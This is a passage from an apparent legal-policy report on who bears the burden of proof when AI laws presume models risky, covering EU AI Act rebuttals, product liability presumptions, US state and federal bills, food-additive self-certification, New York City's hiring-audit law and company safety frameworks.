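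The procedure for contesting a classification is much less detailed than other AI Act procedures. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, a regulation that took effect on 10 August 2026 covers the Commission's own evaluations of models under Article 92 and proceedings that may end in a fine. Under its recitals, available on EUR-Lex, developers facing a fine may comment in writing on the Commission's preliminary findings within a period that the Commission sets. A developer that contests its classification has to rely on the guidelines and on general principles, which do not establish how long it has to answer a draft rejection. ByteDance answered the Commission's preliminary views within a week.

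It is also unclear what evidence a developer can include in its answer to the draft decision. If officials object that a forecast is too uncertain, the developer may by then have a trained model and real test results, and refusing to consider them would leave the right to be heard with little value. But under Article 52(2), developers present their arguments with the notification, and Biondi would not let companies add evidence later under the DMA's similar clause. The better view is probably that a developer can answer new objections with new evidence but cannot wait for the draft decision to start preparing its case, so the exchange over the draft would work as a short investigation.

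The Commission could also test the model itself. Article 92 gives it power to evaluate models, and this power arguably applies while a rebuttal is pending, because the model remains in the systemic-risk class. However, Article 52 does not require officials to use it before rejecting a developer's arguments. With the 36-person evaluation unit that Stan described, they may prefer to reject a weak submission rather than spend weeks finding out whether its conclusion was right.

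Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets, but does not require it to publish its decisions on rebuttals. If a large model is missing from the list, an outsider cannot tell from the list alone whether its developer successfully rebutted the presumption, failed to notify the Commission or stayed below the threshold.

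### Review by the EU courts

A developer can ask the General Court to annul a rejection, normally within two months, and can then appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. A rejection normally becomes final if the developer does not challenge it in time, so waiting for a fine may be too late. The developer's duties continue during the case unless the court suspends them.

EU courts interpret the law for themselves, so they would not have to accept the Commission's view on whether "demonstrate" means full persuasion, and they could annul a rejection based on too high a standard. They are much more cautious about technical judgements. When the Commission makes a complex scientific or economic assessment, the courts traditionally look for a "manifest error" and do not substitute their own opinion. Deciding whether programming and mathematics scores put a model among the most advanced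 would almost certainly be such an assessment.

This deference makes the Commission's own reading of the evidence more important. If reasonable experts disagree about a model, judges will rarely find a manifest error in the Commission's decision, whether it accepts or rejects the rebuttal.

Deferential review still places some limits on the Commission. In *Commission v Tetra Laval* (2005), a merger case, the Court of Justice held that judges must check whether the Commission's evidence is accurate, reliable and consistent, covers everything relevant, and can support the conclusion. A rejection that ignored a developer's comparison with the leading models, or relied on a benchmark that officials had misunderstood, could fail this test.

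An older case may be more useful to developers. The Technical University of Munich wanted to import a Japanese electron microscope without paying duty, and the Commission refused because it considered a European microscope equivalent. In 1991 the Court of Justice held the decision invalid because nothing showed that the experts the Commission consulted knew the relevant sciences, the university had not had a chance to put its case, and the Commission had not given adequate reasons. The Court reasoned that procedural rights matter more when officials have wide discretion over technical questions.

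An AI developer could use the same reasoning if officials rejected a scaling forecast without consulting anyone who understood such forecasts. This argument would be more likely to succeed than asking the judges to interpret the forecast themselves. But winning on procedure may only send the case back to the Commission, and a legal error doesn't necessarily change the result, as happened in ByteDance's case.

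### A threshold from 2023

The 10²⁵ FLOP threshold stays fixed until the Commission changes it, so as the frontier advances, more of the models above the threshold will be less capable than the most advanced ones.

Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to spare local firms. Experts including Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, supported a revision together with a rebuttal mechanism. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), an internal Commission note listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that in April 2026 the Commission had still not committed to an update, and that observers expected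 tens of models to cross the threshold in the coming months.

Some invented figures show the effect on rebuttals. Suppose 10 models cross the threshold in a year and 7 of them match the leaders. The presumption then starts out right for 70% of developers, as in the earlier calculations, and only three have a true rebuttal. If 100 models cross the threshold some years later and 20 match the leaders, the presumption starts out wrong for 80 of the 100 developers, each of whom has a true rebuttal.

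The starting probability also affects how much evidence is needed to reach the right answer. In the earlier example, a negative result on the weak test lowered the probability of the capability only from 70% to 56%. If the starting probability is 20%, the same result lowers it to about 12%. A rebuttal based on weak evidence would then usually be correct, although it might still fail because the developer's arguments were not "sufficiently substantiated".

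The word "exceptionally" is also a problem, because 80 models out of 100 cannot all be exceptions. Officials could ignore the word and routinely exempt ordinary models, but then every developer would have an incentive to file a rebuttal, and a small office would have to read them all. If officials instead required each model to be unusual in some way, most of the 80 would remain in a class meant for the most advanced models, even though they are not that advanced. Raising the threshold would avoid this choice because fewer ordinary models would exceed it.

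Compact models made from larger ones may have a stronger case for rebutting the presumption. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains that the compute behind the larger model counts towards deciding whether the compact one is general-purpose. If officials count compute the same way for the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold, a modest model could inherit a compute figure that is a poor guide to what it can do.

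A higher threshold also has a drawback. Recital 111 gives better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons to adjust the threshold over time. More efficient hardware lets more developers cross it without reaching the frontier, which is a reason to raise it. Better algorithms let developers build more capable models with the same compute, so a model below a raised threshold could still be more dangerous than the leading models of 2023. The Commission could designate such a model individually, but it would need evidence about the model because the presumption would not apply.

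The Commission can also adopt benchmarks alongside compute, and Recital 111 calls for indicators that strongly predict a model's capabilities. With these, developers would know what to submit in a rebuttal. But the same internal note that prioritized the threshold review listed systemic-risk criteria among the items to postpone.

### The developer with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP under Article 52

The developer from the running example has a general-purpose model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and low scores on a few benchmarks. Its first problem under the EU rules is that the scores come too late. It knew before the ten-week training run that the model would cross the threshold, so it should already have notified the Commission, reported its compute estimate to two significant figures and explained the calculation. If it waited for the scores, it missed the deadline and the Commission may fine it.

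Suppose instead that the developer notified the Commission on time, and the Commission agrees to consider the scores with the developer's forecasts. The EU's choice of presumed fact helps the developer a good deal, because officials have to decide only whether the model matches the most advanced models, not whether it is safe. GPT-4 took about as much compute in 2023, and the leading models have improved greatly since then. The developer's model may also be better than GPT-4 because training methods have improved, so the developer cannot rely on compute alone. But it can plausibly argue that its model is behind the frontier.

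The regulator worried earlier that the developer had not tried hard to draw out the model's abilities. Leading developers also improve their models after the main training run, so the useful comparison is between models whose developers have worked equally hard to improve them. If the developer tests its model this way and it still falls far behind, officials have much less reason to suspect that the low scores are misleading.

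The table shows how the three readings of Article 52 would treat different files. It assumes that the developer denies that its model has high-impact capabilities, except in the last row, where the developer admits this.

| What the developer files | Production only | "Manifestly calling into question" | Full persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few low scores, without saying how it ran the tests | Possibly released | Rejected | Rejected |
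| A thorough comparison that leaves officials evenly divided | Released | Could go either way | Rejected |
| A thorough comparison that shows a wide gap behind the leaders | Released | Released | Released |
| Proof of good safety filters on a model that matches the leaders | Rejected | Rejected | Rejected |

The developer's best course is to spend its money on a thorough comparison with the leading models, since that could succeed on any reading of the presumption. If the Commission releases the model from the additional duties, the developer can stop performing them once it learns of the decision. If further training later closes the gap with the leading models, the developer must notify the Commission again and cannot rely on the earlier decision.

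## Burdens of proof in AI liability and licensing laws

Under Article 52 of the EU AI Act, officials judge a model's risks before it has harmed anyone, whereas a court in a product liability case decides whether the manufacturer must pay for harm that has already happened. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) treats software, including AI, as a product. It applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026.

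### When an EU court must presume a defect

Article 10 of the directive requires an injured person to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage. They do not have to show that the manufacturer was careless. Someone who cannot see inside the product may be unable to meet this burden, so the article also creates several presumptions.

Suppose a man with diabetes follows the advice of an AI dosing app, takes too much insulin and sues the developer. If he shows that his claim is plausible, the developer must disclose the relevant evidence it holds. If it doesn't, the court must presume that the app was defective. The court must also presume a defect if he shows that the app broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury, or that an obvious malfunction injured him during ordinary use. The directive's preamble gives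 an exploding glass bottle as an example of an obvious malfunction. Once he has established a defect, the court must presume that it caused his injury if the injury is typical of such a defect.

The disclosure rule addresses a problem that Hay and Spier's model left open, in which a developer submits its three best test results and omits the other twenty. Under the directive, the developer can lose the presumption for omitting them if the court learns they exist.

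Because the directive presumes a defect when a product breaks safety rules, a breach of the AI Act's accuracy or robustness requirements for high-risk systems could help an injured person establish one. The duties on models with systemic risk fit this presumption less well, because many of them concern the developer's conduct, such as reporting incidents, rather than the product. Still, a developer that fails to rebut the compute presumption takes on more duties, and breaking some of them might count against it in a later lawsuit.

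Under Article 10(4), a claimant who still faces "excessive difficulties" in proving their case after disclosure because of technical complexity only has to show that a defect, or its causal link to the damage, is likely. The preamble lists machine learning as a source of such complexity and does not require claimants to explain how an AI system's characteristics make the case harder to prove.

How much Article 10(4) helps a claimant depends on the country. In Germany, a claimant normally has to convince the judge, so "likely" is a much lower standard of proof. Irish courts already require only that a claim be more likely true than not. If "likely" means the same thing, Article 10(4) gives an Irish claimant almost no help.

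### Rebutting the presumption in Dublin and Berlin

Article 10(5) allows the defendant to rebut any of these presumptions but does not specify how. The preamble leaves the standard for the claimant's case to national law, and national courts will probably apply their own rules to rebuttals too, at least until the Court of Justice rules on the question.

Suppose the developer of the dosing app withheld its test records, so the court presumes a defect. The developer then brings other evidence that the app worked properly. The probability that the app was defective, given all the evidence, is p. The table uses 90% for the German standard of conviction, close to the 91% that the Swiss judges in Schweizer's study gave for a similar standard.

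| What rebuttal requires | Irish court | German court |
|---|---|---|
| Some evidence, after which the claimant must prove the defect | Claimant wins if p is above 0.5 | Claimant wins if p is at least 0.9 |
| Persuading the court that there was no defect | Claimant wins if p is 0.5 or more | Claimant wins if p is above 0.1 |

The choice between the two burdens matters only in an exact tie in Ireland, but in Germany it decides every case in which p is between 0.1 and 0.9. Which side has the burden therefore matters much more under a demanding standard of proof.

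If a German court applied its usual rule for statutory presumptions, a developer whose evidence left the judge 80% sure that its app was sound would lose, but it would win in Ireland on the same evidence.

The gap is smaller under Article 10(4), because the claimant must show that a defect is likely before the presumption applies. A developer that brings p down to 0.4 can argue that the claimant has not met this condition. The preamble lets defendants contest every element of a claim and describes the rule as a way to share risk fairly without reversing the burden of proof. That purpose would be hard to reconcile with making the developer prove to a 90% standard that there was no defect, after the claimant had shown only that one was likely.

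EU law limits how national courts can use presumptions. In *W and Others v Sanofi Pasteur* (2017), a vaccine case under the previous directive, the Court of Justice allowed judges to infer causation from serious, specific and consistent evidence, but did not allow a national rule that always treated causation as established once a claimant proved certain facts. National rules also must not make it excessively difficult to exercise a right under EU law, so claimants could challenge a court that let any token evidence end a presumption.

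In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for fault-based claims. Courts would have presumed a causal link between the defendant's fault and an AI system's output if the claimant showed that the defendant was at fault, that the fault was reasonably likely to have influenced the output, and that the output led to the damage. The defendant could have rebutted the presumption. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal.

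### Colorado's presumption in the developer's favour

A legislature can also write a presumption that favors the developer. Colorado's 2024 AI law, Senate Bill 24-205, required developers of high-risk systems to use reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. If the state's attorney general sued a developer that had complied with the law's requirements, the developer was entitled to "a rebuttable presumption" that it had used reasonable care. The basic fact was compliance, mostly with duties to document and disclose, and the presumed fact was reasonable care.

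Colorado's general rule on presumptions follows Thayer, and the AI law did not replace it. To rebut the presumption, an attorney general would have had to bring some evidence that the developer was careless, but would normally need such evidence anyway, because the party that brings the case has to prove it. A Thayer presumption therefore adds very little when it favors the side that does not have the burden of persuasion.

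Yablon's point about anchoring suggests that starting from an assumption of care might still have influenced some judges. The legislature could have protected developers more firmly by requiring clear and convincing evidence to rebut the presumption, or by making compliance a complete defence.

The wording was also partly circular. The presumption applied to a developer that "complied with this section", but the same section contained the duty to use reasonable care. On a literal reading, a developer had to prove reasonable care to get a presumption of reasonable care, so a court would probably have read the phrase as covering only the more specific duties.

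The drafters were clearer elsewhere in the law, where a developer had a defence if it proved to the attorney general that it had found and fixed a violation and followed a recognised framework for managing AI risks. Colorado postponed the law from February to June 2026, and in the 2026 session legislators turned to a narrower replacement without the general duty of care. The presumption is therefore mainly useful as an example of drafting.

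### California and New York allow no rebuttal

California's SB 53 (2025) covers foundation models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. New York's RAISE Act, after amendments in 2026, uses the same threshold. As the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes, both laws use revenue only to identify a "large frontier developer", which has additional duties. In California, a developer is large if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million.

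Both laws use a threshold to define who is covered, and a developer that crosses it cannot avoid coverage by arguing that its model is harmless. The threshold therefore works as a conclusive presumption, much like the reporting rule in Executive Order 14110. A developer can still dispute whether it crossed the threshold or whether its model is a foundation model. A foundation model must be trained on broad data and able to perform many tasks, so a model that only forecasts the weather is not covered.

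The developer with a model trained on 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP would need no rebuttal in either state, because that is a fifth of the threshold. If it had used ten times as much compute, both states' laws would cover the developer regardless of the model's test results. Good results would only improve what the developer reports about the model.

A conclusive rule, which allows no rebuttal, is easier to defend when its duties are light. According to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), the laws in California, New York and Illinois centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Under the earlier cost formula, light duties can make sense even for models that are probably harmless. Publishing a safety plan costs a frontier developer little, so covering a few harmless models may be cheaper than holding a hearing for each one. A conclusive rule that kept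 models off the market would be much harder to justify. According to the California State Assembly, SB 1047, California's vetoed 2024 bill, would have barred release on the basis of "unreasonable risk" rather than compute alone.

### How the FRONTIER Act would block a model

Bills in Congress would give the federal government power to stop a model's release. The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets out a procedure in some detail. Coverage again depends on compute, with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. A new official in the Commerce Department could raise the threshold by regulation and would have to review it at least every two years. A developer could therefore argue that the threshold catches harmless models, but only as a reason to raise it for all developers.

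The bill requires the Secretary of Commerce to find an "imminent catastrophic risk" before restricting a model above the threshold, rather than presuming that such a model is dangerous. The term means a present or impending risk that the model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident of a specified kind, such as a cyberattack.

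The Secretary can begin with a provisional order, based on a preliminary determination and without a technical assessment. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too urgent. It then has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary must hold one and decide within 30 days of receiving the request. At the hearing, the Secretary must hand over the information behind the order and has "the burden of demonstrating that adequate evidence supports the order".

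The bill's list of definitions does not include "adequate evidence", so this may be less favourable to developers than it looks. In federal contracting, an agency can temporarily suspend a contractor on adequate evidence of wrongdoing, which the rules define as enough to support a reasonable belief. To bar the contractor for longer, it generally needs a preponderance of the evidence. If courts applied the contracting definition of adequate evidence to the bill, the Secretary could win even when the risk probably did not exist.

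The standard would also apply when the fact to be proved is itself a risk. The Secretary would need only adequate evidence of a foreseeable and material risk of a catastrophe, not proof that one was probable. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes the Secretary's burden simply as one of "justifying the order". Even though the Secretary would bear the burden of proof, a developer could still lose on fairly thin evidence.

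The bill lets the department appoint its own hearing officer, so the hearing would not have a neutral judge either. A provisional order lasts at most 45 days. To continue the restriction, the Secretary must make a written finding and issue a final order. The final order lasts 90 days, and each renewal requires a new finding. This requirement keeps a restriction based on an early suspicion from becoming permanent by default.

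The developer can also apply to have an order lifted, and the Secretary must answer within 14 days. The Secretary must lift the order if the model would no longer present an imminent catastrophic risk. The provisions on these applications do not assign a burden of proof, so if the evidence is evenly balanced, officials could reasonably place the burden on the developer.

The federal district court in Washington could overturn a final order only if it was arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. Under that test, judges ask whether the Secretary considered the relevant evidence and gave a rational explanation, not whether they would have reached the same conclusion. Except for certain constitutional claims, courts could not review a provisional order until a final order followed. If the Secretary let a provisional order expire after 45 days, a court might never examine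 the evidence for it, even though the delay could have cost the developer a great deal.

The bill also gives outside assessors a burden of proof. The largest developers would have to hire licensed independent verification organisations (IVOs) to judge whether their safeguards are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risks. If a model it had verified turned out to fall short, an IVO would lose its licence unless it demonstrated that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix, and that the developer's failure to act was to blame. This would give an IVO a strong reason to put its doubts in writing, even though the developer pays for the assessment.

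Representative Lori Trahan later revised the bill. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the new version does not override stronger state laws, whereas the July text would have blocked new state obligations on transparency, auditing and incident reporting for frontier models.

### Approval before release

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced in December 2026, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues call it a full licensing regime. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from three House members, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

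*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) promises due process and emergency authority over models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", but does not mention a burden or standard of proof. Representative Celeste Maloy, one of the sponsors, said companies "ought to be able to show they've done their homework" before wide release. That suggests a duty on developers, but a company could show that it had done this work without persuading anyone that its model is safe.

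If Congress passed either bill without assigning the burden, the Administrative Procedure Act might assign it. Under *Greenwich Collieries*, whoever proposes an order in a formal hearing has the burden of persuasion. Granting a licence counts as an order under the Act, so a developer applying for approval would probably have the burden. If the Secretary proposed to block a model that the developer was otherwise free to release, the Secretary would have the burden. The Supreme Court held in *Steadman v. SEC* (1981) that the standard in such hearings is a preponderance of the evidence.

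If the tests leave officials evenly divided about a model, then under these defaults it would stay off the market in an approval regime and go on sale in a blocking regime. Legislators could reverse either result by writing a different burden into the statute.

These defaults apply only if Congress requires a decision "on the record" after a hearing. Otherwise, the Act assigns no burden of proof, and the agency could set one itself or leave the matter open. A developer that lost could still ask a court to review the decision, usually under the arbitrary-and-capricious test. The Act also requires an agency to give notice and a chance to comply before it suspends a licence, unless the violation was wilful or public safety requires faster action.

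The default outcome when officials miss a deadline can matter more than who bears the burden of proof. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticised a proposal for mandatory evaluations by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body. Under the proposal, CAISI could not have blocked a release, and developers could have released their models if it missed a deadline. The institute pointed out that the requirement would be effective only as far as CAISI's capacity allowed. An understaffed agency would let models be released without anyone weighing the evidence, whereas under an approval rule with no deadline it would hold them back, also without anyone weighing the evidence.

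Government evaluators inside companies would reduce the developer's control of the evidence. A regulator with its own test results can support its case without relying on a presumption. Hashim and colleagues report that the SAFE AI Act's emergency powers would start almost immediately, but most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

### Export controls without a published test

The US government has already restricted advanced models without any of these bills. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), the Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June 2026 to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

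A June executive order called for a voluntary framework for government access to leading models before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to disclose information about the framework. A developer therefore cannot look up what it would have to prove to avoid a restriction, or how convinced officials would need to be.

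Export-control law does not settle who must prove whether a model is dangerous. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts the department's decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act's rules on hearings and court review, so neither the default burden nor the arbitrary-and-capricious test applies. A company could still argue that an order violated the Constitution or exceeded the department's legal powers, but those arguments would not normally require a court to decide whether the model was dangerous.

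Export officials review licence applications for some goods and destinations under a "presumption of denial". The regulations generally do not specify whether an applicant must produce some evidence or persuade officials, or to what standard. This presumption can be very strong without resembling either Thayer's or Morgan's, because officials decide case by case what is enough, and courts rarely review their decisions.

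Anthropic's models were unavailable for 19 days. Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, a provisional order could last up to 45 days, but the company would have been entitled to see the government's evidence at a hearing. The text would also have made emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. An official who gave a different reason, such as preventing foreign access to a model, could argue that this limit did not apply.

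Anthropic has circulated a draft bill to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the bill is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and could make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it is now. The comparison with current law partly reflects how few legal limits the government now faces. Almost any statute that required officials to produce evidence would make blocking a model harder, even if it set a low standard of proof.

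## When developers decide for themselves that a rule does not apply

Under the FRONTIER Act, an official who wanted to keep a model off the market would have to defend the order with evidence at a hearing. Many other rules involve no hearing, because the company decides whether the rule applies to it. Even a demanding standard of proof can then have little effect, because nobody else tests the company's evidence unless an authority later decides to review it.

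Most AI laws of this kind are too new to have a track record, though New York City's law on hiring software has a short one. American food law has a long one.

### Food additives

In 1958 Congress required companies to get approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before adding a new substance to food. It made an exception for substances that qualified experts generally recognise as safe for their intended use, a status known as GRAS. Legislators were thinking of things like salt, pepper, sugar and vinegar, according to *Whose Burden Is It Anyway?*, an article on food safety law. The exception works much like a rebuttal to a presumption that an added substance needs approval.

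According to FDA's *Generally Recognized as Safe (GRAS) Notification Program*, a company relying on scientific studies to show that an ingredient is safe needs evidence of the same quantity and quality as an approval would require. But the company judges whether it has that evidence, and it can then sell the ingredient without informing the agency, as PBS News' *What additives are in your food?* (2026) reports.

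A chart by Thomas Neltner and colleagues counts who had judged the "generally recognized as safe" (GRAS) substances in American food to be safe by January 2011. *Erratum* (2013), a correction in *Environmental Health Perspectives*, reproduces the chart.

| Who made the decision | Substances | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Expert panel of the flavour industry's trade association | 2,702 | 58% |
| Individual manufacturers | 1,000 | 22% |
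| FDA | 944 | 20% |

The manufacturers' figure is a round number because companies did not have to report their decisions, so it can only be an estimate.

In 2013 Neltner and colleagues looked at 451 decisions that companies had voluntarily sent to the FDA between 1997 and 2012. An employee of the manufacturer made the decision in 22% of cases, an employee of a consulting firm chosen by the manufacturer in 13%, and a panel picked by the manufacturer or its consultants in 64%. One expert sat on 128 of the 290 panels. These conflicts of interest don't prove that any of the substances is harmful. But companies were willing to show the government these decisions, so the undisclosed ones are unlikely to have been more independent. *Out of balance* (Matouskova, Neltner and Maffini, 2023) concluded that the conflicts persisted.

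In 2010 GAO, Congress's auditor, found that the FDA could not ensure the safety of all new "generally recognized as safe" (GRAS) substances because the agency reviewed only those that companies chose to submit. GAO recommended that every company that decides a substance is GRAS give the FDA basic information about the decision, and that the FDA check these decisions through random audits or some other means.

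Even companies that did submit a decision could avoid an unfavourable answer. Gibson Dunn's *FDA Proposes Mandatory GRAS Notification for Food Substances, with a Time-Limited Streamlined Path* (2026) reports that a company can ask the FDA to stop evaluating its notice, with no regulatory consequences. Of 1,215 notices resolved so far, 231 ended this way. Some companies probably withdrew for innocent reasons, such as missing paperwork, but a company that can withdraw whenever the FDA seems doubtful would rarely be turned down.

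FDA's *Substances Generally Recognized as Safe* (2026), proposed in August, would make notification compulsory. Companies would have to send the agency the basis for each decision, with some exceptions, and a notice that the agency stopped evaluating would no longer count. Most of the information would be public. Comments on the proposal close on 9 December.

The proposal would still leave the decision with the company. According to *FDA cites GRAS oversight gaps in push for mandatory notifications, requests comments* (Sherman, 2026), officials stressed in October that GRAS substances would remain exempt from approval before sale. A company could even start selling before it sent its notice. If it never sent one, the FDA would consider that when choosing which substances to review, which is a mild sanction. For substances already on the market, companies would have a year to file a shorter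 notice without the underlying data.

The consumer group CSPI (2026) welcomed the proposal as a step forward but complained that it lacked clear enforcement and left a gap for the thousands of chemicals already in use. At present, the FDA may not know that there is a substance to review. With the shorter notices, it would at least learn that the substance exists and could then demand a full notice.

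### New York City's hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, requires employers that use certain automated tools to hire or promote people to commission an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. The law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists or replaces" human discretion. Under the city's rules, that means the employer relies on the tool's score alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule a human conclusion. Two employers using the same software can therefore reach different answers about whether the law applies. Each decides for itself, and one that decides it is not covered doesn't have to tell anyone.

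Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, sent 155 students to search for audits and for the notices that employers must give job applicants. The students spent up to half an hour on each employer, as a determined applicant might. Of 391 employers, 18 had published an audit, 13 had posted a notice, and 11 had done both.

Those numbers do not measure how many employers broke the law. An employer without an audit might use no such tool, or might have decided that its tool fell outside the definition. It might also have sent its notices by email, where the students could not see them. The researchers call this "null compliance", meaning that an outsider cannot tell whether a missing audit or notice is a violation. The sample was mainly companies that hire Cornell graduates, so other parts of the job market may differ.

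The researchers also wrote to the employers, and 26 replied. Of these, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One employer published an audit with a long disclaimer saying that, in its opinion, the law did not cover its software.

The audits that employers published reported 386 impact ratios, which compare how often a tool selects members of one group with how often it selects members of the most favoured group. Only nine were below 0.8, the level at which American regulators start to suspect discrimination. But auditors interviewed by Groves, Metcalf and colleagues for *Auditing Work* (2024) said that many tools on the market fall below that level, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it.

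An employer has a good reason not to publish an audit that shows bias. The researchers calculate that ignoring the law costs at most $547,500 a year in fines, whereas a published audit could help someone win a much larger discrimination case. An AI developer would have the same incentive if it had to publish its reasons for thinking a model harmless and those reasons could later be used against it in court.

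In December 2025 New York State's comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how New York City had enforced the law during the law's first two years. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), city officials had found one problem in 32 companies' bias audits, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The city relied on complaints to find violations, but three-quarters of the test calls the comptroller's staff made to its hotline never reached the right department.

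According to DLA Piper, both reviews examined audits that companies had published. They therefore could not show whether employers that published nothing were right to think the law did not cover them. To determine that, an official would need to use interviews and internal records to learn how those employers made hiring decisions.

Enforcement may now improve. The city agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, including interviews and demonstrations of the tools. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has since gained money, staff and a research division, and that its new commissioner has made algorithmic decisions an early priority.

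### Article 6(3) of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act treats AI systems as high-risk if they serve certain sensitive purposes, such as screening job applicants or deciding who gets a loan. Under Article 6(3), the company that supplies such a system (the provider) can conclude that it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task or prepares material for a human to assess. The provider cannot conclude this about a system that profiles people, so for those systems the classification works as a conclusive presumption.

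The burden falls on the provider, which must document its assessment before it sells the system. The standard is whether the risk is "significant", and the provider has a lot of freedom to decide what that means. EU institutions have never given a method for calculating risk, as Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) point out in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*. They warn of "risk hacking", in which providers choose whatever method produces a low classification.

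National authorities can ask for the documentation and can evaluate a system if they have sufficient reason to think the provider misclassified it. They can fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid its duties. In practice an authority has to start with a suspicion, so it matters whether it knows the system exists. The Act originally required providers to enter exempted systems in a public EU database, which is the main safeguard on the exemption. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed abolishing this requirement in a simplification package, but the Council and Parliament kept it in the amendments they agreed in May 2026. Those amendments also postponed the duties for these high-risk systems to December 2027, so the exemption has not yet been properly tested.

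Providers may also redesign a system to fit the exemption. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) uses the word "avoision" for conduct that obeys the letter of a law while defeating its purpose. One example is placing a person between the software and the decision so that the system looks less autonomous, even though people tend to rely too much on a machine's advice. The paper applies this example to the Act's definition of an AI system, but it fits Article 6(3) at least as well, because a provider can say that its software only does preparatory work for a human. An official reading the provider's file would see the human reviewer but could not tell how often that person disagreed with the software.

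### The exemption in early drafts of SB 1047

California's vetoed SB 1047 would have put safety duties on developers of very large models. The "limited duty exemption" in early drafts came closer than Article 6(3) to a rebuttal of a compute presumption. A developer planning to train a model above the threshold could escape most of the duties if it had "reasonable assurance" that the model would not have a hazardous capability or come close to having one. The developer had to allow for a margin of safety and for improvements others might later make to the model.

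The developer had to certify to a new state agency, under penalty of perjury, that the rule did not apply, and explain its reasons. The agency did not have to approve the certificate, so the developer both bore the burden and decided whether it had met that burden.

The threat of perjury would have deterred a developer from certifying a claim it knew was false, but it would have done much less to prevent overconfidence. A developer that sincerely trusted weak tests would not have been lying, and the drafts also protected developers that made a mistake in good faith, provided they reported it promptly and stopped operating the model until they complied. When a self-certification rule punishes only dishonesty, the standard of proof therefore depends on how cautious the developer is. Legislators removed the exemption before they passed the bill, so the duties would have applied to every model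 it covered.

### Company safety frameworks

The leading AI companies have also written presumptions for themselves. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in the version in force in early 2025, required a full assessment whenever a new model was notably more capable than the last one assessed, for example because it was trained with four times as much effective compute. If the company could not show that the model was far enough below a danger threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it. In legal terms this is a Morgan presumption, since doubt counts against the developer. But the company also judged its own case, since its chief executive and an internal official, the Responsible Scaling Officer, made the final decision.

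In May 2025 Anthropic applied this rule against itself when it released Claude Opus 4. One of its thresholds covered models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. The company had not established that Opus 4 crossed this threshold, but said it could no longer clearly rule this out, as it had for every earlier model. It therefore released Opus 4 with stronger protection against theft and filters aimed at weapons-related requests. It did rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the next threshold up, and it kept the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 under the ordinary safeguards.

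OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can carry out tasks on a computer. The company's threshold for "High" capability was that a system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It said it had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent met this threshold, but classified it as High as a precaution and switched on the corresponding safeguards. Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership decides, and a committee of the board oversees the process.

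Anthropic and OpenAI both resolved doubt in favour of caution when no law required it, which is evidence against the view that a company will always clear itself. But neither had to give up a product. They released their models with extra safeguards, which cost money and annoyed some users with legitimate questions about biology. These decisions don't show what a company would do if the cautious answer meant cancelling a launch while a competitor went ahead.

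A company can also change its own rule. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and gave up an earlier commitment to pause unilaterally if its safeguards fell behind its models. The new version relies more on regular published risk reports, which outside experts must review in some circumstances. The company still makes the decision, whereas a developer subject to a statute would have to persuade a legislature to relax the standard.

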